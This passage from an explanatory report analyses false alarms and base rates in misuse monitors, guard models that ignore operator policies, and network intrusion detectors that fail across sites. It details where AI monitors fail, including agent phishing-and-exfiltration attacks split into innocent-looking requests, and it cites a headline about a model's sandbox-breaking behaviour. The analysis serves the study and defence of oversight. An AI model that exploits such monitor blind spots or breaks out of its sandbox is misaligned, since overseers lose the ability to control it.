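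Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors at lower attack rates. One had an AUC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. The odds formula gives a detector ratio of about 4, so at the same threshold the detector's precision would have been about 80% on a test set that was half attacks. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. Its AUC was higher, at 0.930, but its precision at a 2% attack rate was only 9.6% when run with an open-weight model and the monitor's own decision rule.

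Correcting a benchmark score for the base rate is simple arithmetic if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. But the false-alarm rate changes with the mix of benign cases, as it did for Kramár and colleagues' Gemini monitor. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of "hard negatives" (harmless sessions that resemble attacks), their detector's precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

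A small benchmark can also have too few harmless texts to rule out a false-alarm rate that would make most flags wrong. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that screens text for harm. In three categories, including bullying and social engineering (tricking people into giving something away), the measured rates imply that between 18% and 36% of flags would be correct if 1% of texts were harmful. In three other categories the service flagged no harmless English texts, but each category had only 115 to 118 of them, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, at which four flags in five would be wrong. The harmless texts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms.

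As a rule of thumb, a detector that raises no false alarms on $n$ benign cases probably has a true false-alarm rate below $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 benign cases without a false alarm. Showing that a detector meets Platform B's requirement would take more than 300,000.

### How common is misuse in practice?

The formula needs the share of exchanges on a platform that are misuse, which published figures don't give. They do show how much the answer depends on how misuse is defined. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), about a quarter of the sample (60 women and 168 men) said they had jailbroken a chatbot, meaning they had got around its restrictions. Some did it for information and some for entertainment.

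At the other extreme, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that "hundreds" of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries were about poisons, according to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026). Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they have continued since. On a service with 500 million users, 500 such people would be one in a million. But the reported count includes only people OpenAI knew about, and it is of users rather than exchanges.

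The number of banned accounts doesn't show how common misuse is. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from a reported 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Misuse may have grown, but the eightfold rise could also reflect better detection or a change in enforcement, and the total includes bans for using Claude from an unsupported region or breaking the terms of service. Of 398,000 appeals, 42,000 succeeded, but this doesn't show how many bans were mistaken, since most people who lost an account never appealed.

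A company could try to estimate the base rate from its own monitor. If the monitor flags a share $q$ of all traffic, then

$$\pi = \frac{q - F}{D - F}$$

On platform B, $q$ is 0.0509%. With the correct false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the formula gives the true base rate of 1 in 100,000. If the company made a small mistake and used a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, it would get about 1 in 8,000, which is twelve times too high. Having people label a random sample avoids this problem, but on platform B a sample of 100,000 exchanges would contain only about one case of misuse.

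OpenAI has published estimates for another rare event, conversations in which users show signs of serious distress. But it warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that these figures may change significantly as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

### When a false alarm costs little

Axelsson's site had one security officer, who probably had other duties. Since AI platforms mostly respond automatically, a false alarm there need not take up anyone's working time. Let $c_F$ be the cost of wrongly blocking a benign exchange and $c_M$ the harm that blocking a harmful one prevents. Blocking is worthwhile when

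$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} \times c_M > c_F$$

On platform B, blocking a flagged request is justified if the harm prevented is more than about 56 times the harm done by a mistaken block. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that threshold, but help with writing a rude review does not. A precision of 1.8% may therefore be enough to justify a refusal in one area, while being far too low to justify a ban in any area.

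Anthropic made roughly this calculation for Claude Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false alarms. It accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and blocked users still got an answer from a less capable model. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the number of queries sent to the less capable model by about 85% in its tests.

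This is a good reply to Axelsson when the response to an alarm is mild, but it works less well for the people who are interrupted most often. If platform B's 5,000 false alarms a day were spread evenly, they would interrupt one exchange in 2,000, and hardly anyone would notice. False alarms about biology, however, are concentrated among biologists. Even after the update, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

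### Combining alarms from one account

A company can also wait for more evidence before acting against an account. Suppose 10 million accounts send two exchanges each, and 100 of these accounts ask for harmful help both times. The monitor from the table flags both exchanges for 81 of the 100. If its errors on benign exchanges are independent, it flags both for two or three innocent accounts. Precision rises from 1.8% for a single flagged exchange to 97% for an account with two flags, while the detection rate falls from 90% to 81%. In the odds formula, each independent flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.0005, or 1,800.

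But errors are rarely independent. Suppose all the false alarms fall on 10,000 biologists, one account in 1,000, and the monitor flags half of what they send. The average false-alarm rate is still 0.05%, but 2,500 innocent accounts get two flags, and precision among twice-flagged accounts is 3%. Each further flag multiplies the odds that an account is a misuser's by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the monitor flagged the biologists' exchanges as often as the misusers', further flags would not change those odds.

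Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that this case is the realistic one. Detectors of AI-written text also provide direct evidence. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that false alarms clustered within websites, apparently because a site's page template set off the detector. A detector that wrongly flagged one page was therefore likely to wrongly flag others on the same site.

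Innocent heavy users can collect several flags even when errors are independent. If the 10 million accounts each send 100 exchanges in a month, about 12,000 innocent ones will collect at least two flags by chance, but only two or three will collect four. A rule that bans accounts after two flags works for light users but would wrongly ban thousands of heavy ones, so the limit has to rise with the number of exchanges.

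*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* uses optimisation to work out how long a defender should wait after an alarm before acting on it. The exact solution is hard to apply in many situations, so the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, this rule did better than common alternatives, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms.

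Waiting for more evidence suits harms that take time to prepare. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *Risky Business* that OpenAI concluded that creating a biological weapon would take weeks or months of interaction with an AI system. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of prolonged malicious use as well as single dangerous requests. For possible cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary limit on access during a review, once suspicious signals pass certain thresholds. Waiting is much less useful against someone who needs only one answer or who opens a new account for each question.

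### Adding a second check

The remaining reply is to have a more careful reviewer examine each alarm. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated and human reviews that serve this purpose. Suppose a reviewer on platform B confirms 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 of the 90 true alarms and 50 of the 5,000 false ones, which raises precision from 1.8% to 62%.

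This result depends mostly on the 1% figure, which has to be the reviewer's error rate on benign exchanges that the monitor has already wrongly flagged. These are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of them, 1,500 false alarms remain and precision is only 5%. A developer who tests the reviewer on randomly chosen benign exchanges will greatly underestimate this error rate.

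Human reviewers face the same problem. Judging by the median scores, participants in the alarm-judging experiment wrongly escalated roughly a quarter of the false alarms. At that rate, they would raise platform B's precision to about 6%. At the slower group's average of 21 seconds per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take them 30 hours. Experienced staff would presumably do better, especially if they could see information the monitor could not, such as the account's history or proof that the user works in a laboratory.

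## What an alarm means: the semantic gap and local rules

Reviewers can sort true alarms from false ones only if they can work out what each alarm means. Sommer and Paxson complained in 2010 that research on anomaly detection usually left this step to the operator, a problem they called the semantic gap. A typical paper showed only that its detector reliably picked out unusual traffic. The operator still had to find out whether the traffic was harmful and what to do about it.

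The semantic gap exists partly because an alarm may give little idea of what happened, and partly because sites have different rules, so one may forbid what another allows.

Sommer and Paxson give the example of the alarm "HTTP traffic of host did not match the normal profile", where HTTP is the protocol that carries web pages. An analyst learns from this which computer to look at and almost nothing else. The cause could be malware fetching instructions, or the accounts department moving to a new online service.

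### Why accuracy does not close the gap

Suppose an anomaly detector flags every flow that is unlike its training traffic and no others. If 2% of the unusual flows on a network are attacks, 98% of the detector's alarms will be for harmless flows. Making it better at recognising unusual traffic cannot help, since it already does that perfectly.

Some features can never show an operator whether traffic breaks the network's local rules. Sommer and Paxson described a network that allows peer-to-peer file sharing if the content is appropriate and the volume modest. Flow records show that a computer sent 40 gigabytes to strangers, but not whether it sent free software or pirated films. A program can check for some personal data leaving the network, such as bank account numbers, because they follow a fixed format, but only if it reads the payload and somebody has given it the format. Sommer and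 Paxson doubted that a learning algorithm would learn such a rule from examples.

The limit is easy to express. Suppose a share $p$ of the cases with identical features is harmless and the rest are not. The detector has to treat them all alike, so it gets at least this share of them wrong:

$$\min(p,\ 1-p)$$

If 70% of transfers with a certain flow record break no rule, a detector that flags them all is wrong 70% of the time, and one that passes them all is wrong 30% of the time. More training data would give a better estimate of that percentage, but only a new feature could get the error below 30%.

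Local rules make this worse. Sommer and Paxson observed that companies ban things that universities allow, and that departments within one organisation can differ widely. They wanted researchers to demonstrate, not assume, that an anomaly detector can learn the local rules from local traffic. There is good reason to doubt that it can, because traffic shows what people do and not what they are allowed to do. If half a dormitory shares films against the rules, the detector will learn that sharing films is normal. The rules are often vague too. Someone has to decide what counts as "inappropriate" or "too much" at each site, and no detector in 2010 could do that.

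### One request on three AI platforms

Suppose a user pastes in the public description of a flaw in a web server and asks for code that exploits it to take control of a machine.

This is ordinary work at a security-testing firm, provided the client has agreed to the test. The operator of a general assistant doesn't know who is asking and may well forbid it. The operator of a children's tutor would forbid it too, but a pupil who asks is more likely to be curious than to be planning a crime, so having a teacher talk to the pupil makes more sense than a ban. If the user asked only how the flaw works, the general assistant would probably answer, while the tutor's operator might allow it only in a computing class.

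The request is worded the same on all three platforms. If 60% of such requests come from the testing firm, a monitor that reads only the request and applies one rule everywhere will get at least 40% of them wrong. AI monitors read the full text, which gives them much more information than flow records do, but the text often lacks the deciding fact. Anthropic puts exploit development in its "high-risk dual use" category, where the difference between legitimate and harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A user's claim to have permission doesn't prove authorization, because an attacker can make the same claim.

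The right label for a request can even depend on the date. Anthropic wanted Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models could not find. Once another widely available model can find the same kind of flaw, the rule no longer covers requests to find it.

Policy shift is less of a problem for harms that hardly any platform would permit, such as ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, and attacks on the internet's backbone. Anthropic puts these in its strictest category, "prohibited use", and a monitor for them can probably keep its labels when it moves to a new platform. But even this category is not entirely clear-cut, because defenders regularly use some of the techniques in it, such as evading antivirus software. Anthropic concedes this but prohibits the techniques anyway because they could do so much harm.

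### One model under several sets of rules

Anthropic still applies different rules to different customers of the same model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the newer pair also share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access to Mythos and some other Claude models. A request for exploit code to use in an authorised test would fare roughly as follows:

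| Access | Who can have it | Exploit code for an authorised test |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Anyone with a suitable plan | Blocked; an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers |
| Defense Access | Verified organisations and individuals | Not among the listed uses, though checking suspected flaws is |
| Red Team Access | Verified organisations whose testers do offensive work | Allowed |
| Specialized Access | Verified organisations that test systems such as power grids | Allowed, including for critical infrastructure |

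Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent, so moving up a tier lifts only some of the restrictions on a customer.

The tiers establish whether a user is a professional, which is missing from the text a monitor sees. Anthropic checks identity documents, business registrations and, for Red Team Access, evidence such as testing accreditations. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic's approval of one organisation doesn't extend to the customer's other organisations, and within one company an administrator can assign access by role or workspace. This is close to Sommer and Paxson's example of departments with different rules, except that here the software has a record of which department a user belongs to.

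Verification is slow and incomplete. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but is currently taking longer. It warns that its classifiers will still block some permitted work. Anthropic checks customers rather than individual requests, so an approved tester could still attack a system without permission. A product that lets its own customers prompt the model freely cannot yet get approval, which rules out the obvious design for a security chatbot. For code scanning, Anthropic controls the tool instead. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that enterprise customers outside the programme can use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs.

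A block on Fable also doesn't mean that Anthropic considers the request harmful. Its classifiers have a "safety margin": a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and accepted that it would block a large fraction of low-risk requests. In early testing, according to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If that is right, more than half of the old blocks prevented little harm. Another platform that trained its own monitor on those blocks as examples of misuse would have copied Anthropic's safety margin as well as its rules.

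### Guard models that read the operator's rules

Access tiers work for a few classes of customer that the provider has defined, but other operators have their own rules. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) gives the examples of a recruitment chatbot that must not discriminate, a financial adviser that must include certain disclaimers, and an educational platform that must filter out material unsuitable for children. Retraining a monitor for each operator and each rule change would be impractical.

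A policy-reading guard model is the strongest answer to policy shift. The operator writes the rules in ordinary language, and the guard receives them with the conversation each time it runs. Because its verdict depends on both the text $x$ and the policy $r$, it can flag a request on the tutor's platform and pass the same request at the testing firm. In principle, this removes the error floor caused by differing rules. A floor from missing facts remains, because a policy that permits "authorised tests" doesn't help a guard that cannot determine who is authorised.

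Older guard models allow much less adjustment. Llama Guard has 14 fixed categories, and *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that an operator can exempt a category but would have to retrain the model for any structural change. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a built-in list of harms and a slot for the operator's policy, which can redefine an existing category or create a new one. Li and colleagues' guard, which is also called LPG, works from a list of rules and gives a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 4".

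Giving a guard the policy doesn't guarantee that the policy will have any effect. In the tests for *AdaGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard received the policy as context but still used its own fixed list of harms.

Even a guard that followed every rule perfectly would need rules specific enough to decide each case. An instruction to block "inappropriate" material doesn't specify whether the tutor's guard should allow a lesson on password cracking for sixteen-year-olds. Pramod and colleagues argue more generally that any written safety specification is incomplete because nobody can list all harmful intentions in advance.

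### Do these guards follow an unfamiliar policy?

*DynaGuard* (2025) reported state-of-the-art performance on standard safety benchmarks and on unseen rules in DynaBench, its own collection of conversations with custom policies. It also found that training on ordinary safety data helps little with new rules. That training raised a small language model's F1 from 41% to about 80% on ordinary safety tests, but only from 27% to 33% on DynaBench.

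But a guard can score well on custom rules without reading them. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a "bag-of-words" model, which only counts words, without giving it the policy. It reached an AUC of 0.982 on DynaBench. On four of the seven public benchmarks they audited, such a model did so well that the benchmark could not show whether a guard was following the rules.

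A better test changes the rule and keeps the conversation the same. Li and colleagues took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the list and ran the guards again, so the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step before answering. DynaGuard-8B, the only guard in this test specially trained to follow custom policies, changed its verdict in 36%. At that rate, an operator who deleted a ban on exploit code would find DynaGuard still flagging 64 of every 100 requests that the ban had covered.

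Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules, which shouldn't matter. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. The accuracy of another guard, GuardReasoner-3B, rose from 61% to 67%, but its verdict on a given conversation stayed the same only about two thirds of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that special training had weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about a policy. The evidence is only suggestive, because just one such model was in both tests.

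Sadhu and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion. They call the failure "rule blindness" and give the example of a rule that a company must delete personal data within 90 days. A guard correctly flags a company that kept data for 400 days, but it also flags the company when the 90-day rule is missing or replaced by an unrelated one. For every guard and activation probe they tested, deleting, permuting or replacing the relevant rule left accuracy unchanged. Some guards, such as Llama Guard 3, never receive the rule, so they were bound to fail. LPG receives it, yet its verdict barely changed when the researchers swapped the rule for a permissive version.

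To rule out other explanations, they built a benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios. An invented example shows the design:

| | Company deletes the data after 60 days | Company deletes the data after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Allowed | Violation |
| Rule: keep for at least a year | Violation | Allowed |

A guard that ignores the rule gives the same answer down each column, so it gets exactly half the cells right, however well it interprets the scenarios. All the fast detectors showed rule blindness on this benchmark, but step-by-step reasoning avoided it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly pairs policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and gives credit only if the guard gets both right. A guard that ignored the policy would get half the individual verdicts right but none of the pairs.

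The two studies got different results when they removed rules. When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points because the models mostly answered "safe". In Sadhu and colleagues' audit, removing the governing rule made no difference, probably because many of the compliance cases read like violations whether or not one knows the rule, so a guard could recognise wrongdoing from the story alone. If so, a guard is most likely to ignore a local permission when the permitted activity looks harmful, as it does at the security-testing firm.

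Most of these guards are small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and large models that reason at length probably follow policies better. But commercial models are also sensitive to wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that verdicts changed when policies were reworded, even after a check that the meaning was the same. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive judge under one policy and the most sensitive under another. An operator therefore has to test a guard on its own policy, in the wording it will use.

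Step-by-step reasoning is the most promising remedy, but it is slow. LPG, which does most of its reasoning in a compressed form that nobody can read, ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. A platform could use a fast classifier to pick out conversations on sensitive topics, since that step doesn't depend much on local rules, and a slower model to apply the rules to those conversations. OpenAI's topical classifier and "safety reasoner" already divide the work this way, though the reasoner applies OpenAI's own taxonomy.

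### Can an operator rely on a monitor's stated reasons?

A language-model monitor can also explain its alarms rather than report an abnormal profile. For example, it might write that the user asked for code to break into a named company's server, which rule 4 forbids. An analyst can check that explanation against the conversation in seconds, so it seems to close much of the factual part of the semantic gap.

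According to *ConsisGuard* (2026), such an explanation should identify the risk, cite or paraphrase the relevant rule, and connect that rule to what the user wrote. A monitor can meet these sensible requirements without having used the rule to reach its verdict. LPG, for example, had learned to identify the relevant rule but not to apply it. In Sadhu and colleagues' audit, it cited the correct clause 91% to 95% of the time, but reversing what the clause required had almost no effect on its verdict.

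A citation like this still helps a reviewer, who can turn straight to the right rule, but it is a poor basis for automatic punishment. If a company banned an account and quoted rule 4 in its notice, that rule might have played no part in the decision, and the user might have done something it allows.

Explanations can also fail to show when the harm occurred, which matters more as AI agents work through long tasks. Pramod and colleagues describe an agent that commits to sending a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords) at message 25 of a session and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. They gave a monitor credit only if its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. An alarm at message 1 would come before the agent had done anything wrong, while one at message 71 would be correct but too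 late. By this measure, every monitor did poorly on attacks in which the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, even monitors that were good at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones. A reviewer with a correct alarm may therefore still have to read the whole session to find out what happened.

An operator could test a monitor's stated reason for an alarm before acting on it by replacing the cited rule with a permissive one and running the monitor again. If the verdict stays the same, the rule probably wasn't the reason for it, and a person should look at the case. The alarm could still be right, since the conversation might break another rule. The check would require little computation because only flagged exchanges need it. A platform that flags 0.05% of its traffic would need one extra run for every 2,000 exchanges.

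## What happens when a detector is moved to another network

A detector trained on one network can fail on another that has the same rules if the traffic differs enough. Researchers can measure the effect of this input shift by training a detector on data from one network and testing it, unchanged, on data from another.

### Why ordinary traffic varies so much

In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti advise against moving a whole trained detector from one network to another. They quote Sommer and Paxson, who wrote in 2010 about the "immense variability" of network traffic.

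Some of this variability comes from bursts. Most transfers on a network are tiny and a few are very large. Suppose a small office sends about 2 gigabytes in a typical hour. If a designer uploads 60 gigabytes of video in one hour, that hour's traffic is about 30 times the usual amount, though nothing is wrong. Sommer and Paxson noted that totals over long periods are steadier than totals over seconds or minutes. But an attack that lasts two seconds doesn't show up in a daily total.

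A detector can also suffer an input shift while staying on the same network, because the mix of applications changes with the time of day and the season. An office network carries mostly web pages and video calls at 10 a.m., and mostly backups and software updates at 2 a.m. A university detector trained in July will have to handle traffic from thousands of new laptops in September. *Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks with Domain-Adaptive Multi-Modal Learning* (2025) notes that flow data from one time may not match data from another, so most statistical models need rebuilding when the traffic changes.

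Differences between networks are larger still. Factory sensors may send short messages of nearly the same size every second, while a hospital's scanners send huge files at irregular times. *Cross Network Embeddings Transfer for Traffic Analysis* contrasts network traffic with the data in computer vision and language processing, where the meanings of images and words change slowly.

Even identical activity can produce different flow records. In an example from Apruzzese and colleagues, one computer sends another a 100-megabyte file, which takes 8 seconds at 100 megabits per second and 800 seconds at 1 megabit per second. The software that writes the flow records also limits how long a flow can be. It records the faster transfer as one eight-second flow if the limit is ten seconds, but as eight one-second flows if the limit is one second. The port number can differ too, because one network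 may run its remote-login service on port 22 and another on port 4022. The software alone can have a large effect. The original version of UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of laboratory traffic, has 2.5 million flows, while a version that other researchers made from the same recording with different software has 1.6 million.

### How a detector comes to rely on local features

To make a public dataset, researchers typically build a small network, run attack tools on a few of its machines and record everything. Any accidental property of those machines is then correlated with the label "attack". The most obvious case is the network address. If every attack in the data comes from one address, a classifier can get a perfect score by looking only for that address, but it will miss the same attack from anywhere else. Many researchers therefore remove addresses, but less obvious shortcuts remain.

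One of these is the time-to-live value, a number in each packet that every router on the way reduces by one, so that lost packets don't circulate forever. Linux normally starts it at 64 and Windows at 128. Suppose a laboratory's ordinary machines all run Linux, while its attack tools run on a Windows computer. The rule "flag any flow with a value above 100" then makes no mistakes. The table shows what happens when three offices use this rule, if each has 1,000 attack flows and 1,000 benign ones:

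| Site | Attacks flagged | Benign flows flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: attackers on Windows, staff on Linux | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Office 1: everyone on Linux | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Office 2: everyone on Windows | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Office 3: half of each group on Windows | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The detector is no better than a coin toss in all three offices, but its mistakes differ between them. All its errors are missed attacks in Office 1 and false alarms in Office 2. In Office 3 it makes both kinds. The kind of error depends on the new site's traffic, so nobody could predict it from the laboratory results. In a fourth office where attackers used Linux and staff used Windows, the detector would get every case wrong.

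Suppose the training data also contains a feature that really does reflect attacks, such as the number of connections per minute. A rule based on it catches 90% of attacks and flags 2% of benign flows at every site, so its accuracy is always 94%. But a learning algorithm that minimises errors on the laboratory data will select the time-to-live rule, which is 100% accurate there. Collecting more data in the same laboratory would lead to the same selection.

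Campos found a likely shortcut in CIC-IDS2018, the dataset of simulated traffic on which he compared general and expert models. His classifier caught a surprisingly high share of cross-site scripting attacks, even though flow records don't contain the suspicious web request text by which people normally recognise them. Campos suspects that the classifier relied on side effects of how the attack was simulated, such as packet timing or flow length. If so, it would probably miss the same attack from a different tool.

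### The cross-evaluations of 2022

Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained seven kinds of model on each of four public datasets and tested each model on the other three. They used versions of the datasets with the same set of flow features. Their four supervised classifiers had an average F1 of about 88% when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 32% when tested on a different one.

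The results also depended on the direction of the move. When Layeghy and Portmann trained a classifier made of many decision trees on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on BoT-IoT, a dataset of attacks on connected devices, it scored 94.8%. In the opposite direction, it scored 4.9%. They found that this classifier relied mainly on the highest time-to-live value in the flow. That value clearly separated attacks from benign traffic in BoT-IoT, but the classifier trained on BoT-IoT treated nearly every value in UNSW-NB15 as benign.

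But the 94.8% is a poor example of success. Attacks make up 99.6% of the flows in BoT-IoT, so a detector that flagged everything would score an F1 of 99.8%. Two of the four classifiers trained on BoT-IoT got exactly that score when tested on the same dataset.

F1 doesn't usually show whether a detector failed by missing attacks or by raising false alarms, but a very low score can. Classifiers trained on TON_IoT, another dataset of connected devices, had F1 scores of at most 0.4% on UNSW-NB15. Attacks make up 4% of that dataset, so classifiers scoring that low must have missed about 95% of the attacks or more.

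Layeghy and Portmann concluded that anomaly detectors generalise better than supervised classifiers, because the anomaly detectors lost 28 points of F1 on average and the classifiers lost 56. This conclusion is weak because the anomaly detectors scored little better than flagging every flow even on the networks they were trained on. Their F1 there averaged 70%, and flagging everything would have given 67%, since the test data was rebalanced so that half the flows were attacks. On other networks their average fell to 42%, which is worse than flagging everything.

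Apruzzese and colleagues assumed that attacks vary less than networks do. A flood of traffic looks much the same wherever it arrives, and an infected computer has to contact its controller regularly on any network. They therefore used benign traffic from one network for both training and testing, and took only the attacks from other networks. This design measures missed attacks but not how many false alarms a detector would raise on another network, because the detector never sees that network's benign traffic.

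Their detectors for CTU-13, a dataset of botnets (groups of infected computers under one attacker's control), had an F1 of 98% against that dataset's own attacks. With botnets from other datasets in the test, this fell to 80%, and against denial-of-service attacks it was 38%. Some detectors did much better. Those trained on a 2019 dataset of denial-of-service attacks reached 99.5% against that kind of attack across the datasets, even though the other datasets' makers had used different means of attack. Detectors trained on TON_IoT reached 82% against botnets, though their training data contained none. These figures are somewhat higher than a real site could expect, because Apruzzese and colleagues chose the detector that handled each unfamiliar attack best by using labelled samples of that attack, which a real site would not have.

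In another experiment, Apruzzese and colleagues trained new detectors on a network's own benign traffic mixed with attacks from other networks. Nearly all the scores were above 99%. But if every attack comes from another network, a detector could score well by recognising that network's traffic rather than the attack. To check for this shortcut, the researchers mixed the same botnet's traffic with benign traffic from different networks and compared which features mattered most to the resulting detectors. The importance of most features varied between detectors, so the researchers couldn't rule out the shortcut. They recommended that a network's owner infect some of its own machines with the same malware and test whether the detector identifies the malicious traffic.

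### Three tests from 2026

More recent experiments report enough figures to separate missed attacks from false alarms. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one of two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, and tested them on the other, in both directions. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) studied industrial networks, which connect sensors and machine controllers. They trained four small models on the Edge-IIoTset dataset and tested them on two others, Gotham 2025 and WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

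Campos chose two much more similar datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018. They share features and attack types, and their makers used largely the same attack tools, but their network layouts differ. The table covers some models from each of the three papers, including random forest and XGBoost, two standard methods that combine many decision trees. Most of its percentages are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and detection rates.

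| Test | Training → test data | Model | Attacks missed, home → away | False-alarm rate, home → away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 → TON_IoT | Random forest | 4% → 62% | 7% → 62% |
| | TON_IoT → UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.1% → 47% | 0.7% → 84% |
| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset → Gotham | Decision tree | 5% → 43% | 0.7% → 56% |
| | Edge-IIoTset → WUSTL | Decision tree | 5% → 2% | 0.7% → 99% |
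| Campos | 2017 → 2018 | Random forest | 62% → 32% | 2% → 11% |
| | 2017 → 2018 | XGBoost | 53% → 77% | 3% → 0.1% |
| | 2018 → 2017 | Random forest | 31% → 60% | 14% → 9% |
| | 2018 → 2017 | XGBoost | 57% → 71% | 7% → 21% |

False alarms and missed attacks both rose sharply in the test by Hossain and colleagues. The random forest's accuracy was 95.08% when it was trained and tested on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on TON_IoT, but it fell below 40%, worse than chance, when the detector was trained on either dataset and tested on the other. On TON_IoT, the transferred detector flagged 62% of benign flows but only 38% of attacks. Logistic regression, a simpler method, flagged nearly every flow when moved from UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT. Its accuracy was still 77.8%, but only because about 78% of the test flows were attacks.

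The size of the random forest's drop is hard to interpret because some of it may come from having less information rather than from the change of network. Hossain and colleagues used each dataset's full set of features when they trained and tested the forest on the same network, but the transferred versions used only the seven features that the two datasets share. There was no same-network test with only those seven.

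Hakim and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 16 features throughout. All four models had an F1 of 97% on the network they were trained on. With attacks at their natural frequency, the models' F1 was between 18% and 28% on Gotham and between 9% and 13% on WUSTL. The decision tree did little better than chance on Gotham, where it flagged 57% of attacks and 56% of benign traffic. On WUSTL it caught nearly every attack only because it flagged nearly all traffic, as in Office 2.

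Shortcuts were hard to remove in this experiment. Earlier research had found that a classifier could do well on one popular dataset using only the destination port. Hakim and colleagues therefore replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories, including one for traffic with no port, but the models relied on the categories instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic on the training network but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

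This explains why a detector might miss attacks on the new networks, but it doesn't explain the false alarms on WUSTL. Another likely cause is that WUSTL lacks four features that mark the stage a connection has reached. Hakim and colleagues filled them with zeros, so models trained on real values may have treated every flow in the dataset as unusual. They acknowledge that they didn't separate this effect from the others.

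Campos's results are milder and more mixed. When trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, XGBoost had a precision of 99.6% but caught only 23.5% of attacks, so an operator who watched only the alarms would think it was working very well. The random forest caught 68.3%, with a precision of 89.7% and an F1 of 77.6%. In the opposite direction, XGBoost missed more attacks and raised more false alarms. The random forest's precision fell from 87.0% on its home data to 53.8%, even though its false-alarm rate went down. This happened because attacks make up only about 20% of the flows in Campos's 2017 data, compared with about 58% in the 2018 data, so the same false-alarm rate lowers precision more in the 2017 data.

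Whether the random forest did worse after moving from the 2017 data to the 2018 data depends on which score its 77.6% is compared with. Its F1 on the 2017 data was above 99%, but that came from the usual random division into training and test data, which puts flows from the same attack in both sets. When Campos held out whole attack campaigns instead, the best random forest trained and tested on the 2018 data scored 76.7%, so the one trained on the other network did just as well. XGBoost did do worse after the move, scoring 38.1% against 58.0% for a version trained locally.

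This transfer succeeded, but the random forest would still be useless on most networks. At a site where one flow in 1,000 is an attack, its false-alarm rate of about 11% would produce some 160 false alarms for every true one. XGBoost has a much worse F1 and misses three quarters of the attacks, but it would produce around five false alarms for every true one, so such a site might well prefer it.

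### Training again on the second network

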